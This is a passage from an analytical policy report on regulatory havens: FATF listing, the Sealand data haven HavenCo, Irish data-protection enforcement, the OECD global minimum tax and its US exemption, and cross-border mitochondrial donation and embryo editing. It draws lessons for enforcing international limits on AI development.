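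The Task Force now also keeps a milder "grey list". In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimate that being placed on it reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries may be listed when they are already in trouble, so the true effect could be smaller. The threat of listing is also weak against a state with little foreign business to lose. North Korea and Iran have been on the stricter list for years.

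### HavenCo

The term "data haven" was first used as a warning. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, traces it to the 1970s, when European governments passed privacy laws for databases on their territory and some companies responded by shipping their computers and tapes to countries with looser rules. In the 1990s, a group of programmers who called themselves cypherpunks decided that data havens were a good idea because they would protect free speech from governments.

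Two of them, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, helped found HavenCo in 2000. They put its servers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the English coast that a former pirate-radio broadcaster, Roy Bates, had declared an independent principality. HavenCo promised customers fast connections and storage that no court could reach. It banned spam, hacking and child pornography, but allowed almost everything else. The founders spoke of armed guards and machine rooms filled with nitrogen to keep intruders out, and predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

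HavenCo attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites, and the nitrogen-filled server rooms it had advertised did not exist. The company that supplied its cable connection to England went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage, and the backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection. In 2002 an entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand, but the Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them. The family took over HavenCo later that year. Lackey said the family broke their agreement with him within days and that the company owed him $220,000, but Bates's son Michael disputed his account. HavenCo's new rules prohibited copyright infringement, and its website went offline in 2008.

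Lackey had little hope of suing the government of Sealand in Sealand. Grimmelmann wrote in *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) that HavenCo took law itself "a bit too much for granted". Its customers wanted to escape other countries' laws, but they still needed someone to enforce their contracts. The Cayman Islands are much better at enforcing contracts because they have British-style courts and a final appeal to judges in London.

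Sealand survived because Britain had little reason to close it down. Officials concluded in 1968 that Bates was doing no actual harm and that there was no pressing reason to evict him. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters to include the platform, and has claimed jurisdiction there ever since. HavenCo's founders had told investors that, in the worst case, they would accept British law and operate as an ordinary data centre.

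### Ireland and EU privacy law

Ireland has the fast connections, respected courts, banks and access to the EU market that Sealand lacked. Google, Meta, TikTok and other technology companies have their European headquarters there. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office leads most cross-border investigations. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore became responsible for many of the largest cases.

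Critics accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of being lenient to protect an industry that the country depends on. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties claimed that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The Data Protection Commission disputed the count, and its defenders pointed out that the cases were complicated and the companies fought them hard. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland.

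Other European regulators have overruled the Irish one. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but they made it reconsider, and in 2021 it imposed a fine of €225 million. It proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the European board of regulators insisted on one, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion. These cases support the charge of leniency, though the cause could have been Ireland's economic interest, a different reading of the law or a shortage of staff. They also show that a haven cannot easily ignore its neighbours when its main attraction is access to their market.

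### Will AI go offshore?

In *Offshore*, an article for the national security law website Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) argues that AI will follow finance offshore. He imagines a firm that wants to produce misinformation for a party in a neighbouring country's election, though its own country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda could license an algorithm from Ireland, buy data from a country with weak privacy laws, run everything in a Brazilian data centre and send the profits to Guernsey. He also points to shipowners, who register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid strict safety and labour rules. Ships are large and easy to track, so he expects AI to be even harder to control.

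Most of the links in Nussbaum's chain are contracts, which are as easy to move as the software group's royalties. But Brazilian officials can inspect the data centre or shut it down, and the neighbouring country can still prosecute the party that buys the misinformation. Similarly, when a ship registered in Panama docks in Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can still board it and detain it if it is unsafe.

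Tax havens have attracted far more profit than work. Only a small share of research staff are in havens, and Bilicka and colleagues find that a one-point rise in the tax rate reduces investment by 0.8% among companies that shift profits, compared with 1.8% among those that do not. Companies that can move their profits have less need to move their factories. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because tax rules let companies benefit from a move on paper, whereas a ban on dangerous training would apply to the work itself. A developer determined to continue would have to move the machines, and we cannot tell from the tax record how many would do so.

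Nussbaum concedes that the most effective AI systems are large, expensive and owned by companies with a lot to lose, but he expects smaller ones to spread. His argument is much stronger for these smaller systems, because the firm in his example could now download an open-weight model and run it on rented computers, without needing most of the chain.

He suggests governments could make large technology companies help with enforcement, much as they made banks report suspicious customers. FATCA is an encouraging precedent, since banks complied to keep their access to the United States. The Isle of Man data suggest that the duty to report should fall on a supplier with its own reputation to protect, such as a large cloud company, rather than on a firm that its customer controls.

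Even enforcement as successful as Denmark's might not be enough for AI, because stopping 70% of hazardous work could still leave the one project that causes a disaster. Partial enforcement works better for taxes, where closing 70% of the gap recovers roughly 70% of the missing money.

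## The global minimum tax and the gain from undercutting

A low tax rate attracts a company only if no other government collects the difference. In October 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions agreed on a minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, that lets other governments collect it. They negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The EU and several countries outside it began applying the tax in 2024. It covers multinational groups with revenue above €750 million a year and sets a minimum rate of 15% on their profits in each jurisdiction where they operate.

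### Who collects the difference

Suppose a German group reports €100 million of profit in a haven that charges 5%. The haven collects €5 million, which is €10 million below the minimum. Governments can claim this €10 million as a top-up tax, in the following order:

1. The haven can collect it through a domestic top-up.
2. If the haven does not, Germany can collect it from the parent company. This is the parent charge.
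3. If Germany does not either, other countries where the group has staff or property can collect it and divide it by a formula based on employees and tangible assets. This is the backstop.

*Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (Boukal, Janský and Palanský, 2025) uses a similar example in which the group also has a subsidiary in Slovakia. The table shows who would receive the money, in millions of euros.

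| Who applies the rules | Haven collects | Germany collects | Slovakia collects | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slovakia only | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Germany and Slovakia | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| All three | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Once any of the three applies the rules, the group pays €15 million, so the haven's low rate saves the group nothing. If the haven declines to collect the €10 million, another government will. *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery* (Mason 2022) explains that a country that cannot shield companies from the tax does best to join and use its right to collect first. The Swiss government followed this reasoning when it proposed a constitutional amendment to introduce the tax, which voters approved in 2023.

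Without the backstop, groups could avoid the parent charge by moving their headquarters to a country that did not apply it, and governments would be tempted to drop the charge to keep their companies. The backstop removes the tax saving from such a move as long as the group still has staff or property in countries that apply the rules.

Earlier proposals against tax competition tended to reward the countries that stayed out, as Tax Policy Associates' *Britain can still escape the OECD's radical plan* (2023) points out. Under one family of proposals, every country would have taxed companies by the same formula, based on the location of each company's sales, staff and assets. A country could have attracted business by using a slightly different formula or refusing to sign. Under the minimum tax, a country that refuses to sign loses revenue without protecting any company from the tax.

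The three rules make the minimum tax much less vulnerable to defection than a weakest-link good, which fails if any one party defects. The minimum holds if the haven, the parent's country or the backstop countries act. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing to act, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

### Whose consent the tax needs

The tax does not need the consent of most havens, because the parent companies of the largest groups are mostly in a handful of high-tax countries. Devereux and Vella (2023) recount in *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* that when an interviewer asked the OECD's head of tax, Pascal Saint-Amans, about countries outside the deal, he answered "We don't need them". The tax works only if enough large economies apply it, since groups could otherwise arrange their business to avoid every country that did.

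The EU nearly lost this advantage because it chose to introduce the tax by a directive, which required every member state to agree. Poland and then Hungary held up the directive in 2022, and both demanded EU funds that the European Commission was withholding over rule-of-law concerns. Mason observes that even together the two countries lacked the economic weight to resist the tax, but EU law gave each a veto. The member states adopted the directive that December. By July 2026 more than 60 countries and territories had implemented the rules, according to Leigh Thomas of Reuters.

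A haven that joins may not end up richer than it was before the tax existed. Chen (2024), in *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition*, models a large country and a small low-tax one and finds that the large country gains, while the effect on the small country's revenue is ambiguous. A haven that raises its rate from 5% to 15% collects more revenue if more than a third of the profits stay.

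### The exception for factories and staff

Governments disagreed about what the minimum tax was for. Some wanted only to stop companies from reporting profits where they did little work. Others also wanted to stop countries from attracting real investment with low taxes. As a compromise, they excluded an amount of profit that depends on a group's payroll and tangible assets in the jurisdiction:

Top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − excluded amount)

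In 2026 the excluded amount is 9.4% of payroll plus 7.4% of tangible assets. Both rates fall each year until they reach 5% in 2033.

In the earlier example of €100 million of profit in the 5% haven, a subsidiary with no staff or property would owe the full €10 million top-up at the final rates. If it had a factory with a payroll of €200 million and assets of €400 million, it could exclude €30 million of profit and would owe 10% of the remaining €70 million, or €7 million. A subsidiary that owned a data centre worth €2 billion could exclude the whole €100 million and would owe no top-up, even if the haven charged no tax. The minimum tax is therefore much more effective against shifting profits on paper than against a haven's offer to a company that would move its machines there.

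Devereux and Vella show that countries can also compete by giving companies money instead of cutting their taxes. Suppose a haven charges a company the required 15% on €100 million of profit and pays it €10 million in refundable research credits. The rules count the credits as income, which raises the company's profit to €110 million. It has paid €15 million in tax, so it owes another €1.5 million and keeps €8.5 million of the credits. The company would gain nothing from a €10 million tax cut, because another government would collect the full amount.

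### The American exemption

The Biden administration supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed the tax, and the United States threatened the countries that had the backstop. Mason had expected Congress to pass it eventually, because once enough other countries had applied the backstop to American groups, Congress would want the money for the United States.

On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump issued an order withdrawing the United States from the agreement. In May, members of Congress proposed a new section 899 of the tax code, which would have raised taxes on payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including the backstop. On 28 June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the parent charge and the backstop, on their domestic and foreign profits. Congress then dropped section 899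 (Mondaq, 2026).

Other governments objected that their own companies would be at a disadvantage. Mondaq's *US Company Listed Update October 2025* cites media reports that 28 countries, including five members of the G7, criticised the plan in a letter to the OECD. Nevertheless, on 5 January 2026 the OECD published a package that all 147 jurisdictions in the negotiations had accepted, according to its *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

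The exemption is open to groups from any country that meets certain tests, such as a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax on profits at home and abroad. So far only the United States qualifies, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reported when the package came out. American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them.

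The US Treasury argues that the American minimum tax on foreign profits serves the same purpose as the global minimum tax. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, disagree, because the American tax has a rate of only 12.6% to 14% and applies to a group's combined foreign profits rather than to each country separately. In their example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in the first and nothing in the second. The company has paid 10% on the combined $200, so even an American-style tax with a 15% rate would add only $10. The global rules would require $15 for the second country, whatever the company paid in the first.

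### Whether a haven should keep its top-up

The exemption removes two of the three layers for American groups. If a haven abolishes its domestic top-up, European governments can no longer collect the difference from these groups, and only the American minimum tax remains.

In the example of Milin and Georges, suppose the second country is a haven that introduces a domestic top-up of $15. The company has then paid $35 in tax on $200 of profit, which is above 15%, so it owes no further tax at home. If the haven abolishes the top-up, it gives up $15, but the company saves only $5 because the US Treasury collects the other $10. If the company had paid $30 in the first country, its combined rate would be 15% even without the top-up, and it would save the full $15. So abolishing the top-up would appeal most to American groups with heavily taxed profits elsewhere.

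A haven cannot make this offer to American groups alone. Sarson (2026), in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, explains that other governments recognise a domestic top-up only if it does not discriminate. He warns, though, that some havens might abolish their top-up if most of their investment is American. A haven that did so would also lose the top-up it collects from European and Asian groups, which would gain nothing because their home countries would collect the money instead.

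A haven gains revenue by abolishing its top-up only if keeping it would drive away enough business. Suppose the haven's ordinary rate is 5%, and a rival that has abolished its own top-up would attract a share L of the profits the haven taxes. If the haven keeps its top-up, it collects 15% of what remains, or 15(1 − L) for every 100 of its original profits. If it abolishes the top-up and keeps all the profits, it collects 5. Abolition therefore pays only if L is greater than two-thirds. Since only American groups have a reason to leave, a haven where they account for less than two-thirds of the profits should keep its top-up even if it expects to lose all of them.

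The result depends heavily on the haven's ordinary tax rate. At 12.5%, abolishing the top-up increases its tax revenue if it would otherwise lose more than a sixth of its profits. However, American groups would save at most 2.5 percentage points by moving, so fewer would move. The calculation also leaves out jobs and fees, which could make a haven more willing to give up tax revenue. If a haven with no ordinary tax on profits abolished its top-up, jobs and fees would be its only benefits.

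Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, considers it possible that countries will repeal their top-ups to attract American groups. His broader criticism is that the minimum tax restrains the temptation to undercut without removing its source, since companies still owe tax largely where they locate their profits and activities. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) likewise suggests that countries may now have less reason to introduce a domestic top-up.

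A haven could also keep its top-up in name and quietly undo it. Skadden's *Navigating Pillar Two* (2026) warns of arrangements that return the revenue to the companies that paid it, and of taxes that apply only under certain conditions. A haven might, for instance, tax only groups that would otherwise owe the money to another government, and leave American groups alone. In September 2026 the OECD issued guidance that such conditional taxes do not count towards the minimum. The governments have also promised to review by 2029 whether the exemption gives American companies an unfair advantage or encourages them to shift profits.

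### Ireland keeps the money

Ireland's behavior so far fits Mason's argument. It had long attracted multinationals with a 12.5% tax rate, and was among the last countries to accept the 2021 agreement. A bill introduced in autumn 2026 exempts American groups from the parent charge and the backstop but still applies the Irish domestic top-up to them, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026).

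The government has good financial reasons for this. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) reports that the Department of Finance expects the 15% rate to bring in up to €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year after that. A tax partner at Deloitte estimated the gain for 2026 at around €2 billion, from a few of the largest multinationals. Ireland's total corporation tax receipts in the first eleven months of 2026 were €34.7 billion, 18% more than a year earlier, partly because technology companies' profits rose.

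Ireland may be an unusually easy case. Its largest taxpayers, Apple and Microsoft, are American, but they have staff in Ireland and want access to the EU market, so a lower rate in the Caribbean might not tempt them away. But Ireland also depends heavily on such companies. Its fiscal watchdog calculates that without the exceptional part of its corporation tax, the government would run a deficit of almost €11 billion in 2026. If a few large taxpayers credibly threatened to leave, they could put considerable pressure on the government to weaken the top-up.

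### The first results

For 2024, the first year of the tax, the OECD (2026) compared corporate groups just above the €750 million threshold with similar groups just below it, which did not have to pay. Effective tax rates rose among the groups above the threshold, and the OECD found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. It estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue.

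The comparison is sensible because groups on either side of the threshold are probably similar in other ways. But it provides less evidence about the very large groups that shift the most profit, and one year gives companies little time to change their plans for factories. The data also predate the American exemption.

Michel (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the revenue was only about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. He notes that effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points, and calculates from other research that this will eventually reduce investment by about 8%. The OECD's first-year data neither confirm nor rule out this forecast.

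Michel also doubts that the international agreement was necessary. Tax rates rose most for groups whose home countries applied the parent charge, and governments could have introduced such a charge on their own, as the United States did in 2017. But a country that acts alone puts its companies at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to move their headquarters, which is the problem the backstop was meant to solve. The United States could act alone more easily than most countries.

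A separate OECD model estimates that the tax, including the exemption, will reduce profit shifting by between 22.6% and 44.6%, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the effect still is. Boukal and colleagues used tax returns and company reports from Slovakia to estimate that the tax would target 49% of the profits that multinationals had been shifting there. Their simulation could not capture every way companies might change their behaviour.

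Countries have also found new ways to compete. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, studied 223 tax systems and found that the long decline in corporate tax rates appears to have slowed since the 2021 agreement. Low-tax jurisdictions now rely more on subsidies through the tax system, such as incentives tied to real investment, and on special regimes designed to fit the new rules. The January 2026 package eased some of this by allowing certain incentives for spending and production without a top-up tax, up to 5.5% of a group's payroll or of the depreciation of its tangible assets, whichever is larger.

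### What carries over to AI limits

The minimum tax is an encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that governments can make defection unprofitable without the defector's consent. Suppose a developer could save $500 million by training a model in a haven that does not require safety tests. If other countries charged the developer $500 million for access to their markets whenever it skipped the tests, it would have no financial reason to train there. The haven might then require the tests itself and collect a fee for supervising them.

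Such a charge would be harder to apply than a top-up tax. Large groups publish accounts showing their profits and the tax they paid, but a developer might hide an untested training run. If other governments expected to discover only half of these runs, they would need to charge $1 billion to cancel the expected gain. The charge also would not deter a developer that values its lead over competitors more than the money, or one that needs no foreign customers.

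Governments also have less reason to enforce an AI limit against each other's companies than to enforce the minimum tax. A government that collects a top-up tax keeps the money, so self-interest helps to hold the tax agreement together. Inspecting a foreign laboratory costs money, and if the inspections deter all violations, there are no fines to pay for them.

The greatest difference between tax and AI safety is that another government can collect unpaid tax afterwards. If Luxembourg fails to collect €10 million, Germany can collect it the next year, and very little is lost. No government can make up for a catastrophe afterwards. A penalty on hazardous AI work is useful only if it deters the work or leads someone to stop it in time, so a backstop for AI would have to operate before or during the training run.

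Partial compliance is less useful for AI than for tax, and the gap widens as each project becomes more dangerous. Suppose penalties deter two of five hazardous projects, or 40%. If each project independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, so the penalties remove almost 40% of the risk. If each has a 50% chance, the overall chance falls only from 97% to 88%.

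Subsidies should be less of a problem for an AI limit than for the minimum tax. A research credit can return most of the tax to the company, which partly defeats the purpose of the minimum. But when a jurisdiction offers cheap land and electricity to a developer that has passed all its safety tests, the subsidy doesn't undo the developer's compliance.

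## Restricted reproductive medicine in permissive countries

Profits and data cross borders easily, but a medical treatment needs a laboratory, trained staff and patients who are willing to travel. In that respect it resembles AI development more closely than tax does. American rules stop clinics from starting a pregnancy with either of two techniques that alter what a child inherits, mitochondrial donation and heritable embryo editing. Doctors have taken mitochondrial donation to more permissive countries. There are no reports yet of anyone going abroad to create a child with heritable embryo editing.

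### How mitochondrial donation works

Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a small amount of their own DNA. Children inherit it only from their mothers, and faults in it can damage the heart, brain or eyes. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) puts the frequency of disorders caused by these faults at about one birth in 5,000. Women who carry both healthy and faulty copies of this DNA can often have their embryos tested and choose one with few faulty copies, but women whose copies are all faulty don't have this option.

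Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' main DNA with the mitochondria of a second woman. Hyslop's team, in the English city of Newcastle, uses a method called pronuclear transfer:

1. Embryologists inject sperm into the mother's eggs and into eggs from a donor with healthy mitochondria.
2. Each fertilised egg forms two pronuclei, small packets that hold the DNA from the egg and from the sperm. Between 8 and 13 hours after the injection, the embryologists remove the pronuclei from a donor egg.
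3. They put the pronuclei from one of the mother's eggs in their place, using a viral extract that makes the membranes fuse.
4. The embryo grows for five or six days, and a doctor then places it in the mother's womb or the clinic freezes it.

A related method, spindle transfer, moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, before fertilisation. Both methods also transfer a few of her mitochondria. These usually remain a tiny minority, but Hyslop and colleagues note that the mother's mitochondrial type completely replaced the donor's in about 20% of the stem-cell lines grown from such embryos.

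### From New York to Mexico

American clinics have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for this kind of work since 2001. In December 2015 Congress made permission impossible to get by adding a rider to the agency's budget, and it has renewed the rider ever since. The rider bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application to test embryos with "a heritable genetic modification". Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) reproduce the wording in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, which accompany a survey of national laws. The rider does not name mitochondrial donation, but the FDA applies it to the technique.

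John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, and his team treated a carrier of Leigh syndrome, a fatal neurological disorder, without the FDA's permission. She had already had four miscarriages and lost two children to the disease. According to *Three-parent babies*, a review of the field, the team reconstructed and fertilised five eggs by spindle transfer. Four developed into embryos ready for the womb, but only one had normal chromosomes. That embryo became a boy, and less than 6% of his mitochondrial DNA was faulty, according to the review. *Mitochondrial Modification Techniques and Ethical Issues* dates his birth to April 2016, and the news became public that September.

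Zhang's team did the most skilled part of the treatment, the work on the eggs, in New York and took only the embryo to Mexico for implantation. Zhang said he had gone to Mexico because it had no rules, but a federal regulation there, which Baylis and colleagues quote, permits research on assisted fertilisation only for infertility that nothing else can solve. Whether the regulation covered Zhang's patient is debatable, and no known prosecution followed in either country. In August 2017 the FDA wrote to tell him to stop marketing the technique in the United States.

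### Kyiv and Athens

The Nadiya clinic in Kyiv offered pronuclear transfer mainly to women for whom ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had repeatedly failed. The first baby from the procedure there was born in January 2017, and *Development of mitochondrial replacement therapy* reports seven such births by December 2018.

Infertility was also the reason for a trial in Greece. Progress Educational Trust's *Birth expected in mitochondrial donation for infertility trial* reported that the Spanish company Embryotools partnered with a Greek clinic because Spain did not permit spindle transfer. The trial enrolled 25 couples, each with three to eleven failed IVF cycles and none with mitochondrial disease. Over 28 treatment cycles, doctors transferred 19 embryos, which led to seven pregnancies and six children. The children were developing normally when doctors last examined them, at one to two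 years old.

Five of the six children had almost exclusively the donor's mitochondrial DNA. In the sixth, the mother's share rose from 0.8% in the embryo to between 30% and 60% at birth. The mother's mitochondria were healthy, so the increase did the child no apparent harm. In a family with mitochondrial disease, the same increase could have made the child seriously ill.

The Greek regulator approved the trial even though a 2005 law sets a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for modifying the genome of human eggs, sperm or fertilised eggs. The law does not mention mitochondria. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, a 2026 review, counts Mexico and Greece among the countries where such treatments are "allowed or unregulated". Whether a country allows a treatment or simply has no rules on it often becomes clear only when a clinic tries to offer it.

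### Britain's licensed route

Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 and Australia in 2022, according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*. British law allows the procedure only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The clinic and the embryologist who performs the transfer both need a licence, and a committee of the national fertility regulator must approve each patient. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, report that the regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided.

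The Newcastle team published its first results in July 2025, ten years after the change in the law. Of 22 women whose eggs the team had injected with sperm for pronuclear transfer, eight (36%) became pregnant, compared with 16 of 39 women (41%) who had their embryos tested instead. However, each embryo from pronuclear transfer was only about half as likely to lead to a pregnancy. Seven of the eight women who became pregnant after pronuclear transfer had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and the other was still pregnant.

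Doctors could not detect the mother's faulty DNA in five of the children at birth. The other three had 5%, 12% and 16% in their blood, all below the level that causes disease. One child developed high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which both responded to treatment, and another had a mild form of epilepsy that stopped by itself. McFarland and colleagues could not establish whether the procedure had caused any of these conditions. They also caution that levels in blood and urine may not match those in other tissues.

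| Where | Method | Main purpose | Children reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Spindle transfer | Avoiding disease | 1 |
| Ukraine | Pronuclear transfer | Infertility | 7 by the end of 2018 |
| Greece | Spindle transfer | Infertility | 6 |
| Britain | Pronuclear transfer | Avoiding disease | 8 by July 2025 |

### What embryo editing involves

Embryo editing changes the main DNA. In the classic method, an embryologist injects an egg with the gene-editing tool CRISPR at about the time of fertilisation. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen point, and the cell repairs the cut, ideally by copying a corrected sequence the embryologist supplied. The child would have the change in almost every cell, including eggs or sperm, and could pass it on.

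Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that CRISPR may cut an embryo's DNA in the wrong place, that the repair may delete or garble the sequence, and that sometimes a whole chromosome disappears. CRISPR may also edit only some of the embryo's cells, which produces a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells does not prove that the rest are sound.

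Base editing, a newer method, changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Researchers at Columbia University and the company Genomic Prediction reported in a conference abstract that it was efficient and precise in human embryos. But one of them, Dieter Egli, told Undark that such tools "have not extensively been tested in the human embryo".

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. The children's fathers had HIV, and He had tried to make the children resistant by disabling a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. Other scientists who examined his data concluded that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that gives resistance, and that the twins were probably mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits.

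He Jiankui worked in his own country, China, where national guidelines forbade the use of edited embryos in pregnancy but no criminal law specifically did. China could have become a haven for embryo editing, but its government chose to prevent that. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. A 2021 amendment to China's criminal code criminalized implanting edited embryos. The authorities have also taken his passport, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

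### What the laws of 106 countries contain

Baylis and colleagues surveyed the rules on human germline editing in 106 countries. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group whose staff worked on the survey, summarises the findings in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Seventy-five countries prohibit the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. No country expressly permits it, and three have rules too ambiguous to classify.

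This is an unusual degree of agreement, but it leaves plenty of places to look for a haven. Another 28 countries in the survey had no relevant policy on such pregnancies, and almost ninety more were not in it. Honduras, for example, does not appear in the tables for the Americas. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most of the relevant laws predate gene editing and do not mention it. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) also explain in *Response to Levrier re* that the survey team classified countries by the wording of their rules and did not try to predict how courts would apply them.

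### Companies that looked abroad

In 2025, several American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing, and at least two considered working abroad. Bloomberg reported that Bootstrap Bio might start human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. The Honduran plan may have been less definite than Bloomberg's report suggests, since Undark cites an interview in which a founder of Bootstrap Bio spoke of Próspera, a lightly regulated Honduran zone, as a possible site for editing the genes of adults.

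Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, and another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has also closed. The companies cited a shortage of money and internal conflict, according to a press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics in New York and has promised to operate only in the United States. In September 2026, Origin was testing editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the rider.

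### What Emirati law permits

Reports about Preventive suggested that the Emirates might allow embryo editing. Baylis and colleagues classify the country as prohibiting it with exceptions, because the legal provision they quote bars fertility centres from making "non-therapeutic genetic modifications" to eggs and sperm. A company that wants to correct a disease could read that wording as permission.

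Another Emirati rule appears to close that gap. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (64) of 2020* allows fertility centres to experiment on eggs, sperm and fertilised eggs only if the work does not change the human genome and is not for commercial purposes. The resolution dates from October 2020, the month the survey came out, and the survey's tables do not quote it.

The law has become less certain since then. Mondaq's *UAE's New IVF Regulations* reports that a 2023 amendment extended the federal law on assisted reproduction to the country's free zones, but also let each emirate make its own rules. The federal law now applies only where local law has no specific provision. Based on these texts, Preventive would have no clear right to edit embryos for pregnancy in the Emirates today, though a single emirate might be able to grant one. Getting a government to make that deliberate decision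 is harder for a company than using a gap in the law.

### Why one technique moved

The most important difference between mitochondrial donation and embryo editing is probably technical. Mitochondrial donation adds one difficult step to IVF, and skilled embryologists can see within a day whether an embryo has survived it. The Newcastle team completed the transfer in 127 of 160 attempts, and 122 of the resulting embryos were intact the next day. With embryo editing, nobody can be sure before the pregnancy that the procedure has worked, because of mosaicism, and moving to another country doesn't change that.

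Demand is also greater for mitochondrial donation than for embryo editing. Parents who risk passing on an inherited disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so they need editing only if every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders which found that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. If one in 5,000 babies has a mitochondrial disorder, about 740 are born in the United States each year. Many of their mothers could also rely on embryo testing, but clinics abroad found a much larger market for mitochondrial donation as an infertility treatment. Other countries may have more candidates for editing, including perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all carry the mutations for sickle cell disease, but few of these couples could pay for experimental treatment overseas.

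Enhancement could create far more demand. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued at a 2025 meeting in California that the only real use of editing was to improve children, and that most people in the room wanted smarter children. But many genes influence intelligence, each with a small effect, so no company can credibly sell intelligence enhancement yet.

The cost of the procedure is unlikely to be holding embryo editing back. A founder of Preventive estimated in 2024 that it might cost as little as a few thousand dollars per embryo. Developing a reliable version would cost much more, and investors have to pay for that before there are any customers. Berry thought that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, while three scientific and industry associations estimated that understanding the risks would take well over a decade. These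 estimates are compatible because Berry's did not include the time needed to make the procedure safe.

He Jiankui went to prison, a much harsher response than the letter Zhang received. It is hard to tell how much the sentence deterred others, because scientists had also condemned He's work almost unanimously, and either reaction would make a clinic or an investor hesitate. Suppliers are another obstacle. The Broad Institute licenses base editing and some other CRISPR technologies but forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans. A company could ignore the licence in a country where the institute has no patents or cannot enforce them, but would risk a dispute over its business at home.

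Britain had a lawful route for mitochondrial donation, but it was no use to the women who went to clinics in Kyiv and Athens, because the British service is for women who live in the UK and doesn't treat infertility. Embryo editing has no lawful route anywhere, but so far that has not been enough to make it move abroad.

These explanations overlap, and two techniques are too few to distinguish between them. Embryo editing may also have moved to permissive countries unnoticed. The public learned about He's twins only after their birth, and a private clinic with satisfied clients would have no reason to publicize its work. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who spoke to NPR, expects "genome-editing tourism" to come next.

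### Risks to patients and benefits to others

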